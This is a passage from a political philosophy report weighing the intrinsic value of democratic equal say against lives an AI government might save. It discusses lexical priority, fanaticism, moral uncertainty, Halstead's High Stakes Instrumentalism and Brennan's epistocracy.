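Taylor also examines Rawls's direct arguments for the priority of liberty. One appeals to self-respect, which Rawls thinks citizens can base on equal citizenship even if their incomes differ. Taylor calls it an inference fallacy to conclude from the importance of self-respect that the liberties supporting it outrank everything else. He adds that minor restrictions on everyone need not threaten self-respect, since they subordinate nobody. Losing the vote is not minor, but if all citizens lost it together, none would rank below another citizen.

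Another argument is that people should not agree to principles they might be unable to live by. This strongly supports religious liberty, since a believer who expects damnation if she gives up her worship may be unable to obey a law against it. Few people would be unable to obey speed limits they had no part in choosing, though some might be if they lost their say over everything.

Taylor prefers a third argument, that the interest in choosing one's aims freely ranks above the interest in achieving them. People cannot choose their aims freely without freedom of speech and conscience, but he thinks they can without a vote, because political activity is only one of the aims they might choose. He therefore defends political liberty separately, arguing that people need to take part in making law to develop and exercise their sense of justice. On this defence, voting has a value that an AI government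 could not supply, however well it protected speech. But the defence requires voting to be indispensable. People also exercise a sense of justice on juries, in trade unions and in arguments about what the law should be, so it is more plausible that voting helps them develop that capacity than that nobody could develop it without voting.

Arneson shows how much of Rawls's theory could survive without elections. He imagines a ruling party that carries out Rawls's principles without the democratic rights. The party gives freedom of speech, conscience and association strict priority over economic benefits, and it lets all citizens organise and petition the government. He adds that if such a regime could maintain itself only by unjust repression, it should give way. Someone who believes in the priority of liberty could therefore accept the end of democracy, unless there is a separate justification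 for including the political liberties on the list of basic liberties. Arneson also suggests, in discussing proposals to add economic freedoms to that list, that the best version of the theory may drop lexical priority. Rawls shares part of the worry, since he keeps the list short to avoid weakening the most essential liberties.

### Lexical order and continuity

Suppose, though, that equal say does have absolute, or lexical, priority. We can then write each possible outcome for the country as a pair (s, d), where s is 1 if citizens have an equal say and 0 if they do not, and d is the number of deaths averted each year. The pair (s, d) is better than (s′, d′) if s is greater than s′, or if s equals s′ and d is greater than d′. So (1, 0) is better than (0, 100,000), which is better than (0, 0).

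Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, includes an axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, the middle one is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best with some probability p and the worst otherwise. Such a p always exists if the weights are finite. For example, if a year of equal say were worth twice as much as averting 100,000 deaths, and the worst outcome were getting neither, p would be one half.

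Lexical priority breaks this axiom. The natural way to extend it to gambles is to compare the expected value of s first and consider deaths only if there is a tie. A gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise has an expected s of p, whereas averting 100,000 deaths for certain without equal say has an expected s of 0. The gamble is therefore better whenever p is above zero. When p is zero, the gamble is (0, 0), which is worse, so the two are not equally good at any probability.

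Now let p be one in a million. Suppose the country has lost its democracy, and the AI system governing it will avert 100,000 deaths next year. Some citizens have a plan to restore elections that involves switching the system off and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If it fails, the country will have neither elections nor the AI system. Under lexical priority, they should go ahead. If a year of equal say is worth nine hours of life, as in the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth about three hundredths of a second to each citizen, while the system's work is worth 22 days.

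Violating continuity is not in itself a mistake. Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that many people would refuse to risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however unlikely the harm. But a defender of absolute priority would accept a severe harm, 100,000 deaths, for a tiny chance of advancing political equality.

Giving equal say infinite value within ordinary expected utility theory doesn't help. In one of Martin Smith's examples, a doctor chooses among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs are infinitely bad in expectation, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. A country would likewise have no reason to prefer a tiny risk of dictatorship to a large one. Ranking options first by the expected value of s avoids this problem, but the verdict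 about the one-in-a-million plan remains.

Absolute priority would also affect ordinary policy, because almost anything a government does might slightly change democracy's chances of survival. A health minister choosing a hospital site would have to pick the one less likely to contribute to a coup decades later, and she could consider the patients only if the chances were exactly equal. This reverses the tie-breaker view, since lives would matter only when the options were equally safe for democracy.

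### Absolute rules and uncertainty

Moral philosophers have found the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing the innocent. Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences, it is unclear how sure of his guilt a rescuer must be before shooting.

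Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to all lexical views. If any chance of breaking the rule is enough to forbid an act, then a court that must never punish an innocent person can never punish anyone. The hospital case is the democratic version of this problem. If the rule instead applies only to acts that are certain to break it, it will hardly ever apply. A country that abolishes elections might restore them later, and a country that keeps them might lose them anyway, so no decision is certain to deprive citizens of their say. Absolute priority therefore fails on either reading of the rule.

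That leaves a cut-off between zero and one. Suppose no number of lives can justify a risk of more than 1 per cent of losing democracy, but enough lives can justify a smaller risk. Putting an AI system in charge of road safety carries a risk of 0.9 per cent, and putting it in charge of vaccination carries a separate risk of 0.9 per cent. If each reform saves enough lives, the country may adopt either one, whether or not it adopts the other. But together they carry a risk of about 1.8 per cent, so it may not adopt both. Huemer argues that this violates a plausible principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The cut-off would also reward a government for splitting a bill that is too risky into two separate bills.

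The country could instead apply the cut-off to the total risk over a longer period. But a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which might go unnoticed in any one year, adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century, so a cut-off of 1 per cent a century would forbid much of ordinary government. The 1 per cent figure also needs a justification, as thresholds on deaths do.

Martin Smith proposes ignoring some risks because they are abnormal, rather than because they are improbable. Roughly, an outcome is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A coup in a long-established democracy is abnormal, so a health minister could ignore it when choosing a site for a hospital. The proposal is sensible in that case, but it is much less helpful when a country considers handing power to an AI system, because there is no record of what normally happens afterwards.

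### Other ways out

Huemer considers whether an absolute rule could apply only to what people intend, since people may know their own intentions with near certainty even if they don't know the consequences of their acts. Such a rule could forbid a government to aim at ending democracy but allow it to risk ending democracy for a good enough purpose. Huemer doubts that people always know their own intentions. The rule has a worse problem when applied to democracy. A government that gave an AI system full control to save lives could say that it foresaw the loss of equal say but didn't intend it, and the rule would then permit the handover its supporters want to forbid.

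A defender of Rawls might say that saving lives protects liberty, because dead people cannot vote or speak. Taylor accepts a limited version of this argument, that people cannot freely form their plans under a constant threat of violent death. But a yearly risk of 1 in 500, in a country where people live to 80 on average, is nothing like that threat.

A more generous version would count every life saved as a gain in liberty. This would not help if equal say were the only liberty that counted, because the people the AI system saved would have no vote either. But they would have freedom of speech and conscience, so in the case of 100,000 deaths one could weigh 3 million additional years of life with those freedoms against a year of voting for 50 million people. Rawls's rule allows this comparison because it permits trade-offs between basic liberties, but the comparison requires the kind of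 weighing that lexical priority was supposed to prevent. And if every safer road counts as a gain in liberty, there are hardly any gains in welfare over which liberty would take priority.

Reading the priority as a rule for institutions is more faithful to Rawls. His principles apply to the constitution and other basic institutions, and legislators and judges then work out the details. On this reading, he is telling a legislature which reasons it may act on rather than ranking gambles. A legislature may not take away the vote for the public good, just as a court may not convict a defendant to calm a riot. The health minister can choose the better site, since neither choice takes away anyone's vote.

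Rules like this are useful because officials judge exceptions badly and because citizens can count on a right that does not depend on the latest forecast. But courts would still need a standard of proof for laws that might take away people's vote. A country would also need a reason to adopt the rule when the alternative would save three million lives over 30 years. The reason might be that claims of such large benefits usually turn out to be false, but that reason weakens as the evidence improves. It might instead be that equal say is worth more than three million lives, but the rule itself can't support that judgment.

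### Tiny chances of vast gains

The fanaticism objection doesn't by itself support instrumentalism, the view that only results matter, because anyone who adds up lives without limit faces a similar problem. Suppose a government can save 100,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion, most of whom will live in the distant future. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, so a government that maximised expected lives saved would take it and almost certainly save nobody. The same reasoning could favour abolishing elections for a tiny chance that an AI system would one day govern trillions of people well, even if it would probably govern badly.

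Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard fanaticism is to avoid in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Applied to this case, their argument starts with 100,000 lives saved for certain. Exchanging this for a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten times as many looks like an improvement, and so does each further exchange of the same kind. After about 13,800 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is one in a million. Someone who accepts every exchange gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Someone who stops along the way turns down a tenfold gain to avoid a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, which allows every exchange to be an improvement even though the last gamble is no better than the original certainty.

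Hayden Wilkinson accepts the gamble. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), he argues that rejecting all such gambles has worse implications. People who do so must either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let their judgments change sharply with tiny differences in probability. They may also have to let a choice depend on remote facts that it cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. These are serious problems, but few governments would avoid them by gambling 100,000 lives on a one-in-a-million chance.

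Giving equal say absolute priority leads to fanaticism more easily than maximising expected lives does. Someone who maximises expected lives will give up 100,000 certain rescues for a one-in-a-million chance only if that chance is of saving more than 100 billion people. Someone who gives equal say absolute priority will give them up for the same chance of securing a single election. Absolute priority therefore does worse when the stakes are confined to one country. This is a reason to give equal say a finite weight, but it does not show that the weight should be zero.

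Instrumentalists can avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on the value of outcomes, but this also helps the democrat. Suppose saving 100,000 lives is worth 50 points, saving any larger number is worth less than 100, and equal say is worth 101. Then keeping equal say for certain outweighs saving any number of lives for certain. Yet a one-in-a-million chance of keeping it is worth only about a ten-thousandth of a point, so the country should save the 100,000 people instead. The democrat can therefore give equal say absolute priority when there is no risk, without fanatically pursuing tiny chances of keeping it. But under a ceiling, each additional life saved counts for less than the one before. Martin Smith objects to ceilings in general for this reason, since it means placing different values on the wellbeing of different people.

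## Choosing when unsure whether democracy has intrinsic value

Someone who has weighed all these arguments may still be unsure which of them is right. She could know how many deaths an AI system would prevent and still not know whether losing an equal say would matter in itself. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss how to act under it in *Moral Uncertainty*. They list political philosophy among the subjects they did not cover. The nearest application seems to be *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, in which Barrett and Schmidt (2024) argue that moral uncertainty gives some support to the principle that a state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. That principle would limit an elected majority as well as an AI system. Nobody seems to have applied the rules for moral uncertainty to the value of democracy itself,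 so the applications below are this report's own.

### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues think people should usually treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. They call the strength of the reasons for an option, according to a moral theory, its choiceworthiness. For each option, a decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence (degree of belief) in that theory and adds up the results. The best option has the highest total. This explains why someone who thinks animals probably have no rights might still avoid factory-farmed chicken. Eating it would be a serious wrong if animals do have rights, and giving it up is only a small sacrifice.

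Suppose a legislator in the invented country of 50 million has a 20 per cent credence that a year of equal say is worth 0.005 life-year (about 44 hours) to each citizen, and an 80 per cent credence in pure instrumentalism. The expected value of each citizen's say is then 0.001 life-year a year, or 50,000 life-years a year for the whole country. She should act as if she were certain that a year of equal say is worth about nine hours to each citizen, and keep democracy unless the alternative would avert more than 1,667 deaths a year.

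| Deaths averted each year | If a say is worth nothing in itself | If a say is worth 44 hours a year | Legislator with 20% credence in the 44 hours | Credence in the 44 hours needed to keep democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Move | Keep | Keep | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | Move | Keep | Move | 60% |
| 100,000 | Move | Move | Move | None is enough |

The last column is the most useful, because few people could say whether their credence is 10 or 20 per cent. Before giving up elections to save 50 lives a year, the legislator would have to be more than 99.4 per cent sure that instrumentalism is true. Hardly anyone could justifiably be that sure of a contested theory in political philosophy. So even a convinced instrumentalist should probably keep democracy when the gap in outcomes is small.

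The same reasoning can support other doubtful values, however. Wall's natural aristocrat thinks it fitting that the most competent should rule. If the legislator gives a 4 per cent credence to the view that such rule is in itself worth 44 hours a year to each citizen, the net value of equal say falls by a fifth, and she should give up democracy at 1,333 deaths a year instead of 1,667. She cannot count uncertain values only when they favour elections. She still needs a weight for equal say, and now she needs a credence too.

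### Following the most likely theory

A simpler rule is to act on the theory one finds most likely. The legislator would then follow instrumentalism and give up elections to save 50 lives a year, or even one.

But the result of this rule depends on how she counts theories. Instrumentalists disagree about which results matter, and some give extra weight to the worst off while others just add up welfare. If her 80 per cent credence in instrumentalism is split evenly among five versions, each has 16 per cent, and the view that a say is worth 44 hours becomes her favourite. She would then keep democracy even if this meant 5,000 more deaths a year, although she should give it up under all five versions. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed treating two theories as one only if we can be certain that they will never differ on what we should do. MacAskill and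 colleagues reply that, by this test, almost everyone has only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. They imagine a woman who is 98 per cent sure that benefits to the worse off matter more, but divides this credence equally among 98 slightly different versions of that view. Her favourite theory is then a rival in which she has 2 per cent credence.

She could avoid counting theories by choosing the option that is most likely to be right. But this also ignores how much is at stake, and it can rule out good compromises. Suppose that replacing democracy would avert 2,000 deaths a year, and that a partial transfer, which makes the AI system's advice binding in a few policy areas, would avert 1,500 of them while taking away a fifth of citizens' say. An instrumentalist would prefer to replace democracy. Someone certain that a say is worth 44 hours would prefer to change nothing, since a fifth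 of citizens' say is worth 50,000 life-years a year and the partial transfer saves only 45,000. The legislator therefore knows that the partial transfer is not the best option, whichever view is right. She should still choose it, because its expected value is 35,000 life-years a year, compared with 10,000 for replacing democracy and zero for doing nothing. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point about someone evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters, who should choose an act that is slightly wrong either way over one that might be extremely wrong.

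Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, has since raised the further problem that following the favourite theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory one has any credence in. Suppose a legislature leans towards instrumentalism in spring, when it decides whether to hand planning law to an AI system that would avert 10 deaths a year. By autumn it leans towards the view that a say is worth 44 hours, and it decides whether to hand over hospital policy, where the system would avert 800 deaths a year. Each area accounts for a tenth of citizens' say. The legislature hands over planning and keeps hospitals. The reverse would have been better on either view, because citizens would have lost the same amount of say and the system would have averted 800 deaths a year instead of 10.

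### Whether the two views share a scale

To calculate an expected value, the legislator has to assume that a life-year matters equally on both of her views. MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons are easiest when two views differ on a single issue. For example, if one utilitarian counts only human welfare and another also counts animal welfare, it is natural to suppose that a human life is worth the same on both theories. Similarly, the legislator's two views agree about the value of lives and disagree only about whether equal say has value of its own.

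Some defenders of equal status hold a view that is harder to fit on this scale. Christiano thinks citizens owe it to one another to obey democratic decisions, and a theory of what people owe one another need not include an exchange rate with life-years. Someone who came to accept it might conclude that more was at stake in politics than she had thought, or that the same amount was at stake but lives made up a smaller part of it. MacAskill and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. It could be utilitarianism with more concern for the badly off or with less concern for the well off, and nothing in the theory seems to settle which.

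If a say is worth 44 hours a year, this ambiguity changes little, because a life-year would count for only about half a per cent less on the second reading. The choice of a common scale can matter far more. Suppose the legislator gives 1 per cent credence to the view that equal standing has value for each pair of citizens, which makes a say worth more in a larger country. Suppose she also assumes that this view agrees with ordinary counting about a town of 1,000 people, where a say is worth nine hours a year on both. In a country of 50 million, pair-counting then makes each say worth 50,000 times as much, or 50 life-years a year. Even at 1 per cent credence, the total is 25 million life-years a year, more than the alternative could save by preventing every death in the country. If she instead assumes that the two views agree about a country of 50 million, pair-counting makes no difference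 there.

Philosophers call this swamping, where a theory held with low credence decides the matter because so much is at stake according to it. Brian Hedden gives a similar example using total and average utilitarianism. On one way of putting the two theories on a common scale, we should quadruple the world's population and halve its average happiness unless we are more than 99.9999999916 per cent sure that average happiness is what matters. MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases like this do not show that theories can never be compared. That seems right, and it makes the simple calculation reasonable for someone torn between instrumentalism and the pluralist view, though less reasonable for someone torn between instrumentalism and Christiano's view.

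### Rules that need no common scale

For theories that cannot be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation. Variance measures how widely a theory's scores for the options are spread around their average. The rule rescales each theory's scores until all have the same variance, then takes the expected value as before. They describe this as giving every theory "equal say". Their first argument is that a theory scoring all options the same would never influence a decision, so theories have equal influence when their scores are equally far from being uniform. Their second argument, which they find more compelling, starts from complete uncertainty about which theories one will believe. Theories then have equal influence if a tiny increase in credence in any of them would improve the expected decision by the same amount, judged by that theory's own scores.

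The rule gives odd results if the legislator considers only two options. If the gap is 50 deaths, keeping democracy loses 1,500 life-years a year on the instrumentalist view, while giving it up loses 248,500 on the view that values a say at 44 hours. Normalisation makes these differences equal, so the legislator follows the theory in which she has 80 per cent credence and abolishes elections. Now suppose she normalises over four options: keeping democracy, or moving to an AI system that averts 50, 5,000 or 100,000 deaths. The two views then have almost the same variance before normalisation, so the rule gives the same result as the simple calculation, which is to keep democracy if the gap is 50. MacAskill and colleagues recognise that such rules are sensitive to how one divides up the options. They answer that one needs a measure of how much of the space of possibilities each option takes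 up, but such a measure is hard to imagine for every possible way of governing a country. Gustafsson's objection also applies to this rule, as it does to others that avoid comparing theories.

Bargaining is another way to avoid a common scale. The legislator imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence, and asks what they would agree on. With 80 instrumentalists out of 100, a simple majority vote would ignore the other 20. One proposal is therefore to let each option win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The instrumentalists then face a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, which gives them a reason to settle for something like the partial transfer. But delegates who cared only about elections would trade away their votes on everything else, so even a small group of them could have a lot of influence on this question.

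The simplest proposal is to divide resources between theories in proportion to credence and use each share as its theory recommends. A report for the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, considers this approach for charitable giving. It suits constitutions less well. A country could leave a fifth of its policy areas to voters, but the rule would give them that fifth whether the gap in outcomes was 50 deaths or 100,000.

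### A small credence in absolute priority

Now suppose the legislator is 99 per cent sure of instrumentalism and gives the other 1 per cent to the view that equal say has lexical priority over lives. If both views value lives alike, giving up equal say has a 1 per cent chance of being infinitely worse than any number of deaths, so its expected value is infinitely bad. She should then keep democracy even if 100,000 more people die each year as a result, and the same would be true if her credence were one in a billion. But she should presumably also have some credence that it is absolutely wrong to let people die when one could save them. Both options are then infinitely bad, and the calculation may not give an answer.

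Jacob Ross has suggested that we should give absolutist theories no credence, or only an infinitely small one. MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held such views. For democracy, one could add Rawls, who gave the political liberties a qualified priority. MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, because there is some tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They think whatever solves one problem should solve the other. This is a fair defence of their rule against its rivals, but the legislator still doesn't know what to do.

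MacAskill and colleagues also suggest a different scale, on which an absolutist and a utilitarian agree about how bad a lie is rather than how good it is to save a life. On this scale the absolutist gives lives infinitely little value, so a small credence in her view no longer outweighs everything else. An instrumentalist cannot agree with an absolutist about the intrinsic value of equal say, because she thinks it has none. But a pluralist can agree with the absolutist about equal say and with the instrumentalist about lives. If the absolutist and the pluralist both value equal say at 250,000 life-years a year, a 1 per cent credence in absolute priority adds only 2,500 life-years a year to its expected value. MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural for the theories to agree about lives, but suggest dividing one's credence between the two scales. Because lives count for so much on the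 new scale, a small credence in it may be enough to stop absolutism from determining every choice.

Variance normalisation avoids infinite values by treating absolute priority as a view that puts keeping democracy in one class and every alternative in another. Among the same four options, a 1 per cent credence in this view is enough to favour keeping democracy when the gap is 50 deaths a year, but not when it is 5,000. Ted Lockhart's earlier rule makes the best and worst options equally far apart on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives absolutists too much influence. If the worst outcome on a utilitarian's scale is 10 billion people living in agony, the rule counts a single lie under absolutism as equally bad, and a 1 per cent credence in absolutism decides almost every choice.

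The legislator could also cap the value of equal say, for example at one life-year per citizen for each year of it, since few people would give up a year of life for the right to vote during another. At 1 per cent credence, absolute priority would then add 500,000 life-years a year to the expected value of equal say. She would keep democracy at a gap of 5,000 deaths a year and give it up above about 16,700. A believer in absolute priority would rightly object that the cap misrepresents her view. But the legislator has to act on all the views she takes seriously, and the cap is hardly unfair to this one, since a 1 per cent credence in it still decides the middle case.

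### Keeping the choice open

Moral doubt is a separate reason to keep elections if abolishing them is hard to undo. A country that keeps elections can still abolish them later, but one that abolishes them may be unable to get them back, even if its people come to see that an equal say matters.

*Truth and Uncertainty in Political Justification* argues more generally that doubt about facts or values calls for caution in politics. For example, it argues that even if eating meat were in fact seriously wrong, that alone would not justify banning meat if politicians could not be confident of it. This seems right about bans. But it is less clear which choice is cautious when one takes away people's say in government and the other means that 5,000 more of them die each year.

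MacAskill and colleagues provide a way to measure the value of waiting. They value moral information by how much it would improve a decision. In one of their examples, the head of a foundation is 99 per cent sure that better conditions for hens have no value, but it still makes sense for her to spend over a quarter of her budget to find out for certain.

The same method works for elections. Suppose the gap is 5,000 deaths a year for 30 years, the legislator again has 20 per cent credence that a say is worth 44 hours, and abolishing elections is permanent. Abolishing them now has an expected value of 100,000 life-years a year, or 3 million in total. If the country waits until it knows whether a say has that value, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will abolish elections and save 150,000 life-years in each remaining year, and a 20 per cent chance that it will keep them. Waiting therefore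 has an expected value of 120,000 life-years for each remaining year, which makes it the better choice if the answer comes within five years. At a gap of 2,000 deaths a year, it would be worth waiting up to almost 24 years, and at 8,000, less than four months. If the country could easily restore elections, it should not wait, because it could save lives while it looked for the answer.

There is no reason to wait for an answer that would not change the choice. When the gap exceeds 8,333 deaths a year, even someone certain that a say is worth 44 hours would give up democracy, so a legislator unsure only between that view and instrumentalism need not learn which is true. An inquiry may also make no difference because it is unreliable. At a gap of 5,000 deaths, she would need a credence of 60 per cent in the 44-hour view to keep democracy. If she started at 20 per cent, an inquiry could raise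 her credence that far only if it gave the right answer at least about 86 per cent of the time, and no method in political philosophy is that reliable.

A country could hand over a few policy areas and see whether citizens felt demeaned. But if an equal say has value even for people who don't mind losing it, as some defenders of equal status believe, the trial could not show whether citizens had lost something of value. Deaths cannot be undone either. A country that waits five years at this gap loses 25,000 people, and the legislator estimates an 80 per cent chance that democracy had no intrinsic value to protect. If the country has learned nothing by then, that is some evidence that waiting another five years would not help.

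## Whether real democracies already make errors serious enough to cross a threshold

Halstead (2016) argues in *High Stakes Instrumentalism* that existing democracies already face the choice of whether to give up democracy to prevent a catastrophe. He claims that nearly every theory of democracy lets severe injustice override an equal say, and that every existing democracy routinely commits severe injustice. Someone who would give up democracy only to prevent a catastrophe might otherwise expect never to face the choice, because the gaps of 5,000 and 100,000 deaths a year are hypothetical.

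### The premises

Halstead calls a procedure democratic only if it gives everyone an equal say, so he counts a constitutional court as undemocratic even if voters created it.

1. If some procedures would lead to severe injustice and others would not, a country ought to use one of the others, even if they are all undemocratic.
2. Every existing democracy often commits severe injustice in most areas of policy, and no democratic procedure open to it would prevent this.
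3. Some undemocratic procedure would prevent it.
4. So every existing democracy ought to use undemocratic procedures in most areas of policy.

He calls the first premise High Stakes Instrumentalism. Pure instrumentalists accept it, and he argues that Christiano, Joshua Cohen and Rawls do too. The premise can also favour democracy, since it requires elections if nothing else would stop a dictator from starving a province. And if several procedures would avoid severe injustice, the value of an equal say may still determine which one to use.

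Halstead does not defend the third premise. He says he is unsure whether undemocratic procedures are superior in this way, and thinks only that there is a reasonable chance they are. His paper therefore gives people who value an equal say a reason to investigate the alternatives, but not yet a reason to adopt one.

AI advice is an obvious candidate for the missing alternative, because a capable system could make recommendations in most areas of policy. But if voters follow good advice, the second premise is false, so the argument works only if voters hear the advice and reject it. Halstead mentions such a case, in which the British government dismissed David Nutt from its drugs advisory council after he set out the scientific view of how harmful different drugs are. Halstead attributes the dismissal to popular pressure.

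The third premise also requires the undemocratic procedure to produce no severe injustice at all, which is a very high standard. If elections led to severe injustice in ten decisions out of a hundred and an AI system did so in one, High Stakes Instrumentalism, as Halstead states it, would favour neither. He could revise it to prefer the procedure with fewer severe errors, but he would then have to say how many fewer would justify losing an equal say.

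### Drug policy

Halstead argues that drug laws are severely unjust, partly because the penalties are out of proportion to the harm. In Florida, selling ten grams of ecstasy carried a sentence of 3 to 30 years. He cites estimates that ecstasy causes one episode of acute harm in every 10,000 uses, and horse riding one in 350. Ten grams is about 80 doses, so on these figures a sale of that size would cause acute harm in about one case in 125. He adds that American prisons and jails held 560,000 people for non-violent drug offences in 2010.

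His other reason is that prohibition creates criminal markets. He puts the deaths in Mexico's drug war at around 30,000, which is now certainly too low because the killing continued.

Sawyer and Wagner (2026) count 362,000 people in American custody for drug offences, about a third fewer than the earlier prison figure, though the two counts may not cover the same offences. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research group, says about 20 per cent of incarcerated Americans are there for drug offences and police still make almost a million drug arrests a year.

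This is good evidence of serious injustice, but it does not show that all these people should be free. The comparison with horse riding works for ecstasy and some other drugs, but much less well for heroin or fentanyl.

### The war on terror

Halstead's other detailed case is the American response to the attacks of September 2001. Most Americans supported the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq when they began. By his figures, the wars killed over 6,800 American servicepeople and at least 170,000 civilians in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. They had cost more than $1 trillion, and he expected the total to reach at least $4 trillion. He concludes that the policy killed 55 times as many people as the terrorism it was supposed to prevent.

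The ratio compares deaths in the wars with past deaths from terrorism, whereas a defender of the wars would use the deaths they prevented as the comparison. But the wars would have had to prevent about 177,000 deaths to offset the deaths in them, which is hard to believe. Later events also support the judgment, since the United States left Afghanistan in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power.

The Iraq case gives less support to rule by experts. American officials incorrectly told the public that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and voters made a mistake partly because they trusted people who were supposed to be better informed.

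Halstead's remaining cases are climate policy, factory farming, foreign aid and immigration controls, where most of those harmed have no vote.

### Whether the errors are democratic

A democrat might say that real democracies are so unequal that their mistakes don't count against democracy. Halstead proposes testing whether a policy would change if the majority's expressed opinion changed, and because of that change. He thinks drug laws would change, at once or after the next election. But if most Americans wanted to stop Hindus from practising their religion, the policy would stay the same, because the constitution protects religious freedom. He grants that special interests may have undue influence over climate and animal welfare policy, but he thinks a large enough shift in opinion would change those policies too.

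He adds that even if the objection were true, it would not be enough to defend democracy. Democracy's supporters would still need a more democratic procedure that avoided the errors, and such a procedure would presumably follow public opinion, which supports many of the policies in question.

This reply is strong against proposals that would only make government follow opinion more closely, but weaker against reforms that might change opinion, such as better schooling, public deliberation or reliable AI advice. People who give a pollster a quick answer might think differently after a week of hearing evidence.

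### Different senses of "severe"

The first premise rests on what philosophers of democracy accept, so "severe" must mean in the second premise what it means to them. Halstead looks for injustices that all or nearly all reasonable theories of justice would condemn, by which he means theories that make no obvious and gross moral mistakes. But someone can think a law severely unjust and still think a majority has the right to pass it.

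Christiano takes this position about unjust laws that do not violate public equality. Cohen exempts only "the most fundamental requirements of justice" from the normal priority of political equality, and does not say there how many requirements that covers. Rawls holds that a majority may not override a social minimum or the basic liberties.

Drug policy probably crosses Rawls's line, since long prison terms for nearly harmless conduct seem to violate the liberty of the person. It less clearly crosses Christiano's, because many citizens sincerely believe that prohibition protects people. He could object more easily if everyone could see that the police enforced the law unequally. The war on terror mostly wronged foreigners and left American citizens as equal to one another as before, so on Christiano's account the wrong could at most outweigh the authority of the decision to wage it.

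Halstead suggests that road safety policy, the ban on paying kidney donors and laws against stem cell research are also errors. Yet Christiano uses stem cell research as an example of a dispute that people should settle by voting. Halstead therefore needs a broad sense of "severe" to claim that democracies commit severe injustice in most areas of policy, and a narrower one to claim that nearly all democratic theorists would let such injustice override a vote. He has a good case that some democracies commit severe injustice in the narrower sense, which is more than many defenders of democracy assume.

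### One decision or a whole area

Halstead argues that High Stakes Instrumentalism applies only to the particular decision, or set of decisions, in which democracy would go wrong, so one severe injustice does not permanently condemn a procedure. But nobody knows in advance which decisions those are, so in practice a country would have to transfer a whole class of decisions.

The case for transferring power away from democratic control is stronger when errors recur for the same reason. Drug penalties have been harsh for decades, and public attitudes seem to keep them that way. Even there, a court or commission with only the power to cap sentences might prevent most of the injustice, while legislatures kept control of policing, treatment and the licensing of medicines. A disastrous war is a weaker reason to transfer power, because it is little evidence of how a country's voters will judge the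 next one.

Even without a threshold, weighing outcomes against the value of citizens' say can support transferring power over drug laws to another body. Spread over about 340 million Americans, the 362,000 people in custody serve about nine hours per resident each year. Suppose a citizen's entire say is worth nine hours of life a year, and drug laws account for a hundredth of that, or about five minutes. If a year in prison is a tenth as bad as losing a year of life, a body that cut drug imprisonment by more than about a tenth would do more good than the lost say was worth, assuming nothing else got worse, such as drug deaths. These totals leave out how unevenly the burden falls, since a few hundred thousand people serve all those hours.

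### Brennan's competent electorate

Brennan judges democracies by how voters decide, rather than by the injustice they produce, as Halstead does. Under the competence principle in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions.

Brennan compares voters to jurors in a criminal trial. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a Muslim defendant because of his religion. He thinks none of these defendants has a duty to accept the verdict, even if it is correct, because the jurors exposed them to undue risk. A jury's good decisions in other cases would not create such a duty. Brennan thinks the same principle applies to voters, because they also impose serious decisions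 on people who cannot opt out.

Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy by limiting his principle to who should not have power. This makes the principle easier to defend, but it also means the principle gives no authority to an AI system. If every incompetent voter were excluded, the competent voters would be in charge.

Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that a voting exam would be unjust too, since reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark. He thinks the exam would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, and that universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. But he admits that a ruling party could abuse the exam and that nobody knows how well it would work. He suggests trying it in one American state first.

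The comparison with juries is weaker than it looks, because a judge can easily dismiss a biased juror without ranking citizens in general, whereas a voting exam would affect millions of people. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann 2022) argues that there is no way to identify politically competent citizens. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Objection* (2019) argues that Brennan's preferred system would probably lead to worse outcomes.

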